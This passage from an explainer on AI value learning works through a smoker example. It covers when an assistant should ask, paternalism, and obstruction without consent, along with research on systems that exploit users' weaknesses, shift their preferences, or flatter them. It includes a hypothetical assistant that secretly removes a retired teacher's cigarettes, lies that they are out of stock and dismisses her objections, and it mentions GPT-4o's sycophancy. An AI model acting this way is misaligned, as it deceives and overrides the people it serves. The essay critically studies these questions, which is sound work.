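At a 30% chance, asking is not worthwhile if its penalty exceeds 0.6. The assistant should then say nothing, which is a reasonable default because the smoker can still buy cigarettes without its help.

Asking is also not worthwhile if the answers are too unreliable. Suppose the smoker gives the wrong answer one time in ten, perhaps because a craving has temporarily changed their judgement. Asking is then worth 0.3 × 0.9 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.5 = −0.38, which is worse than silence. With these numbers, asking is better than silence only if the smoker answers correctly more than about 98% of the time.

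The assistant can do better by asking on a calm Sunday morning and remembering the answer. Even if the answer is still wrong one time in ten, acting on it gains an average of 0.12 per evening, or 2.4 over 20 evenings, and asking subtracts 0.5 from that total only once. However, a wrong answer would now do harm on 20 evenings instead of one, so the smoker needs an easy way to correct it.

The 30% and the −6 don't come from the smoker's log. Someone has to bring in other evidence, such as surveys of smokers, and make a normative assumption about how bad an unwanted cigarette is compared with how good a wanted one is. The calculation is still useful because it shows which of these numbers affect the decision. For example, if an unwanted cigarette were worth −2 instead of −6, the offer would be worth −0.8 and the assistant should still ask.

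### Declining to promote, reminding and obstructing

An assistant that tries to keep people from smoking could be accused of *paternalism*, which is interfering with someone's choices for their own good. How serious the accusation is depends on what the assistant does.

Declining to promote smoking means not bringing up cigarettes unprompted. An assistant doesn't need the smoker's consent for this, because the smoker can still buy cigarettes and the assistant has no duty to advertise them. But if the smoker asks where to buy a packet and the assistant pretends not to know, it is obstructing the smoker and lying.

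Reminding means bringing up something the smoker has said they care about, such as a plan to quit by the summer. The assistant may not need permission to mention the plan once if the smoker has told it about the plan. It needs permission for regular reminders, and the smoker should be able to withdraw that permission at any time. Reminders every evening at six could become nagging, and a smoker might reasonably want to quit without hearing about it from their phone.

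Obstructing means making it harder to smoke, for example by refusing to order cigarettes or blocking payments at the corner shop. The assistant needs the smoker's explicit consent in advance, covering what it will block, for how long and how the smoker can cancel. A smoker can want to quit without consenting to obstruction. Many of the smokers who turned down the deposit account in the Philippine trial may have wanted to quit but not to be penalised if they failed.

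Even a smoker who consented to the block may try to cancel it during a craving. The block is nearly useless if they can cancel it instantly, but if they can never cancel it, they are stuck with it even after careful reconsideration. A one-day delay is a reasonable compromise. It gives the craving time to pass and still leaves the final decision to the smoker, who can agree to the delay when setting up the block.

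A careless assistant could do the most harm to someone who smokes willingly. Imagine a retired teacher who smokes two cigarettes on her balcony every evening. She has discussed the risks with her doctor and decided that the pleasure is worth it. Her assistant relies on the fact that most smokers want to quit. Without asking her, it removes cigarettes from her grocery orders and tells her they are out of stock. She smokes less because cigarettes are now harder to get, and the assistant records this as progress. When she complains, it attributes the complaint to craving.

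The teacher can't prove the assistant wrong, because it counts smoking as relapse, stopping as recovery, and any objection as a symptom of her addiction. Steinhardt and Evans's example of Bob showed that behaviour can't prove that a smoker wants to smoke, but the teacher's case shows why an assistant shouldn't conclude from this that he doesn't. The assistant has to accept some statements, made in suitable conditions, as settling what a person wants.

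Her case also shows that being right about most people is not enough. If 1,000 smokers matched the American figures and the assistant obstructed all of them, it would override 323 people who did not want to quit. It would also obstruct many of the other 677 without their permission. The health gains to those 677 might outweigh the annoyance to everyone else, but the assistant could get most of those gains by offering everyone the block and letting them decide. A real drawback of asking for consent is that it would miss smokers who are in denial about wanting to quit, like one version of Bob.

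### Using a model of someone's weaknesses against them

An assistant that knows the smoker is weakest at six can time its reminders well. A tobacco company with the same knowledge could time its advertisements equally well. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate this problem with a system that recommends videos. Every day it picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. Five features of each video, such as its genre, relate to what the user likes. Another five are tricks, such as cliffhangers, which hold the user's attention without giving them anything they value. The chance that the user watches the whole video is

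P(watch) = exp(−T² − W²)

T is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and W is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100T² to the user, compared with 0 for whatever else they would have done. The tricks therefore affect what the user watches but not how much they get out of it. Two invented videos show the effect:

| | T² | W² | Chance of watching | Value to the user |
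|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | 5 |
| Cliffhanger | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

A system designed to get the user to finish a video picks the cliffhanger, and one designed to serve the user picks the documentary. Gorman and Armstrong averaged their results over 150 simulated users. A system that used knowledge of both the users' tastes and their weaknesses to get them to watch succeeded about 77% of the time and left them worse off, with an average reward of about −2.4. A system that chose the video best suited to their tastes got them to watch only about 46% of the time, but gave them an average reward of about 3.

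Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only people's weaknesses can influence them only through those weaknesses, whereas one that knows only their values has to offer them something they want. They recommend that AI systems learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases first and then inferring values from behaviour.

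The simulation supports this only in part. Among the systems that tried to get people to watch, the one that started with knowledge of their tastes did the least harm. But it learned their weaknesses from what they watched, and its recommendations got worse for them over time. So withholding information about people's weaknesses from a system may only delay the harm if its reward still depends on their behaviour. In this simulation, users benefited overall only from the system that aimed to serve them.

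The recommendation is also hard to put into practice. Most methods for inferring values from behaviour need a model of people's mistakes, and an assistant without one couldn't foresee the smoker's craving at six. A more practical safeguard is to restrict how anyone can use the model. For instance, the smoker could let the assistant use the model for reminders but forbid it to share the model with the shop.

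The size of the harm depends on the formula Gorman and Armstrong chose. If they had valued a perfectly suited video at 15 instead of 10, which amounts to assuming that users' alternatives to watching were less worthwhile, even the exploitative system would have benefited the average user, though less than the system that aimed to please them.

### Changing the preferences a system serves

An assistant could also satisfy people by changing what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that no system people interact with has a neutral effect on their preferences, because each makes some actions easier than others. The paper describes preferences as layered, from passing urges and practical goals to identity and broad values, all of which can change. It also cites evidence that people often come to like an option more after choosing it, especially when they had no strong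 preference beforehand. An assistant that put cigarettes on an undecided smoker's shopping list every week might help turn them into a willing smoker.

This makes it hard to say how well an assistant has done. Suppose a smoker wants to quit, and the assistant can either support them or keep them supplied with cigarettes. After a year of support they would be glad to have quit. After a year of cigarettes they would have given up on quitting and be happy to smoke. With some invented scores:

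| Plan | Judged by what they wanted at the start | Judged by what they want after the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Support quitting | 6 | 6 |
| Keep supplying cigarettes | −6 | 8 |

The last score is the highest because it is easier to keep someone supplied with cigarettes than to help them quit successfully. An assistant that maximised its user's eventual satisfaction would keep supplying cigarettes, and the user would be sincerely grateful. Always using the starting preferences would avoid this, but the assistant would then ignore any later change of mind. If someone took up smoking at 20 to fit in with a band, it would still be buying them cigarettes at 40, long after they had stopped wanting to smoke.

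Micah Carroll and colleagues set out this dilemma mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They showed that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want. They also compared eight definitions of alignment that account for changing preferences. Each either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

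Kanwal and Tran propose regulating how a person's preferences develop instead of trying to satisfy the preferences they have at any one moment. They want people's values to stay coherent, rest on good information and have the person's reflective approval. They also want limits on manipulation, and systems that leave people more able to act for themselves. Reflective approval isn't enough on its own, because the satisfied smoker in the table might approve of what happened. The conditions about information and manipulation are more useful here, because we can check whether the assistant told the smoker the truth about the risks without first deciding which of the smoker's preferences should count.

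They also point out that public health bodies treat preferences for smoking as legitimate targets for intervention, because misinformation, addiction and people's surroundings help to create them. Intervention is easier to accept from a poster at a bus stop, which everyone can see and argue with, than from a private assistant that gradually changes what one smoker reads, because neither the smoker nor anyone else may notice the change. Wanting cigarettes also doesn't by itself make the retired teacher's preference a symptom of addiction or misinformation. An assistant that wants to change someone's mind about smoking should therefore tell them so, give its reasons and stop if they ask it to.

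### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies that make AI assistants already have to decide how far a model should look beyond a user's request. Anthropic trains its model Claude with *Claude's Constitution*, a description of the values and behaviour it wants. The document distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants the bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then follow the user's approach.

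Claude should also consider the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Askell and Carlsmith suggest drawing on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. They call enabling unhealthy patterns corrosive, and paternalism and moralising disrespectful. In the smoker's case, avoiding one of these faults risks committing the other, so Claude has to use its judgement. Askell and Carlsmith also tell Claude to ask when a request is really ambiguous, but they count asking more questions than necessary during simple tasks as a fault. This trade-off about when to ask is the same as in the grocery example, but without numbers.

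OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) says that models need to understand human values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

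The Spec's passage on long-term interests, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. For example, the model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email. But its role is to support the user's reflection, so even if it can predict what they will conclude, it should not act as though they had already concluded it.

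This rule still applies if a system could learn people's values by predicting what they would choose after reflection. Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that a month of careful thought would lead the smoker to quit. That prediction may be excellent evidence of what they value, but it doesn't give the assistant permission to cancel tonight's cigarettes, because the smoker hasn't done that thinking or made that decision. The assistant can offer them the information it expects would change their mind.

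The two companies approach reliance somewhat differently. Askell and Carlsmith consider it acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should consider that. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about them having other support. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the value of human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

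These standards could conflict when a smoker depends on an assistant to block cigarette purchases. The smoker might be delighted with the arrangement, which would satisfy Anthropic's test, but never get better at resisting a craving without it. Still, someone who uses a block to do what they have decided to do is arguably more able to act for themselves, so the arrangement might meet OpenAI's standard too.

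Mowshowitz argues that many of the Spec's new examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because in each one several considerations support the same answer. The angry email seems to be an easy case of this kind, since waiting until morning does little harm and most people would be grateful for the suggestion. But the smoker's craving returns every evening, and an assistant that kept suggesting they think it over would end up nagging.

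Writing rules for a system also doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the document, and OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though its rules already discouraged sycophancy.

### Standards for a role instead of preferences

A more fundamental proposal is to stop using preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should meet normative standards appropriate to its social role, meaning standards for how something in that role ought to behave. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. A system with a narrow job would follow standards specific to that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

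Their argument against using one person's preferences as the target runs roughly as follows:

1. A reward function has to put everything a person values on a single scale, but some values have no common measure.
2. People's preferences change over time and differ between contexts, so "satisfy this person's preferences" often has no definite meaning.
3. Learning a reward function is therefore suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another.
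4. A general assistant has a much broader job, so it needs a different target.

The first two premises fit the smoker well. They may be unable to say how many months of life an evening with friends at the pub is worth, and may want different things at six o'clock and on Sunday morning. A defender of reward functions could reply that a system can represent unsettled values with a set of rankings, and changing ones with a function that varies over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such richer representations for modelling people. But a standard for good assistants could determine whether the assistant should follow the six o'clock preference or the Sunday one, which a richer representation would not.

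Role standards also explain why some conduct is wrong even when nobody knows what a particular smoker values. A good shopkeeper sells cigarettes to an adult who asks for them, but doesn't wait outside the office at six to offer a discount to someone who is trying to quit. A good assistant doesn't lie about what is in stock, and the retired teacher could rely on that standard without having to prove that she smokes willingly. A standard against hidden influence would also apply whatever the smoker ended up wanting.

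Under the proposal, an assistant still has to learn what people value. A good assistant helps its user with what matters to them, so it has to find out whether this user wants to quit. Role standards limit what it may do based on a guess, which reduces the damage when the guess is wrong.

Tobacco companies, doctors, shopkeepers and smokers all have an interest in how assistants treat smoking, and they might also disagree about the standards. If most smokers wanted strict obstruction, a simple vote could impose it on the minority who didn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore favour agreement over adding up everyone's preferences. Both groups of smokers could probably accept a rule that assistants may obstruct only people who have asked for it. Those who want to quit could ask for obstruction, and the others could decline it.

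It may be harder to agree on what role an assistant has. Someone who asks a secretary to pick up a packet of cigarettes expects to get one. A nurse might try to talk them out of it, and a friend could reasonably do either. An assistant that orders the groceries, monitors its user's heart rate and chats with them in the evening partly fills all three roles, which have different standards for whether it should buy the cigarettes.
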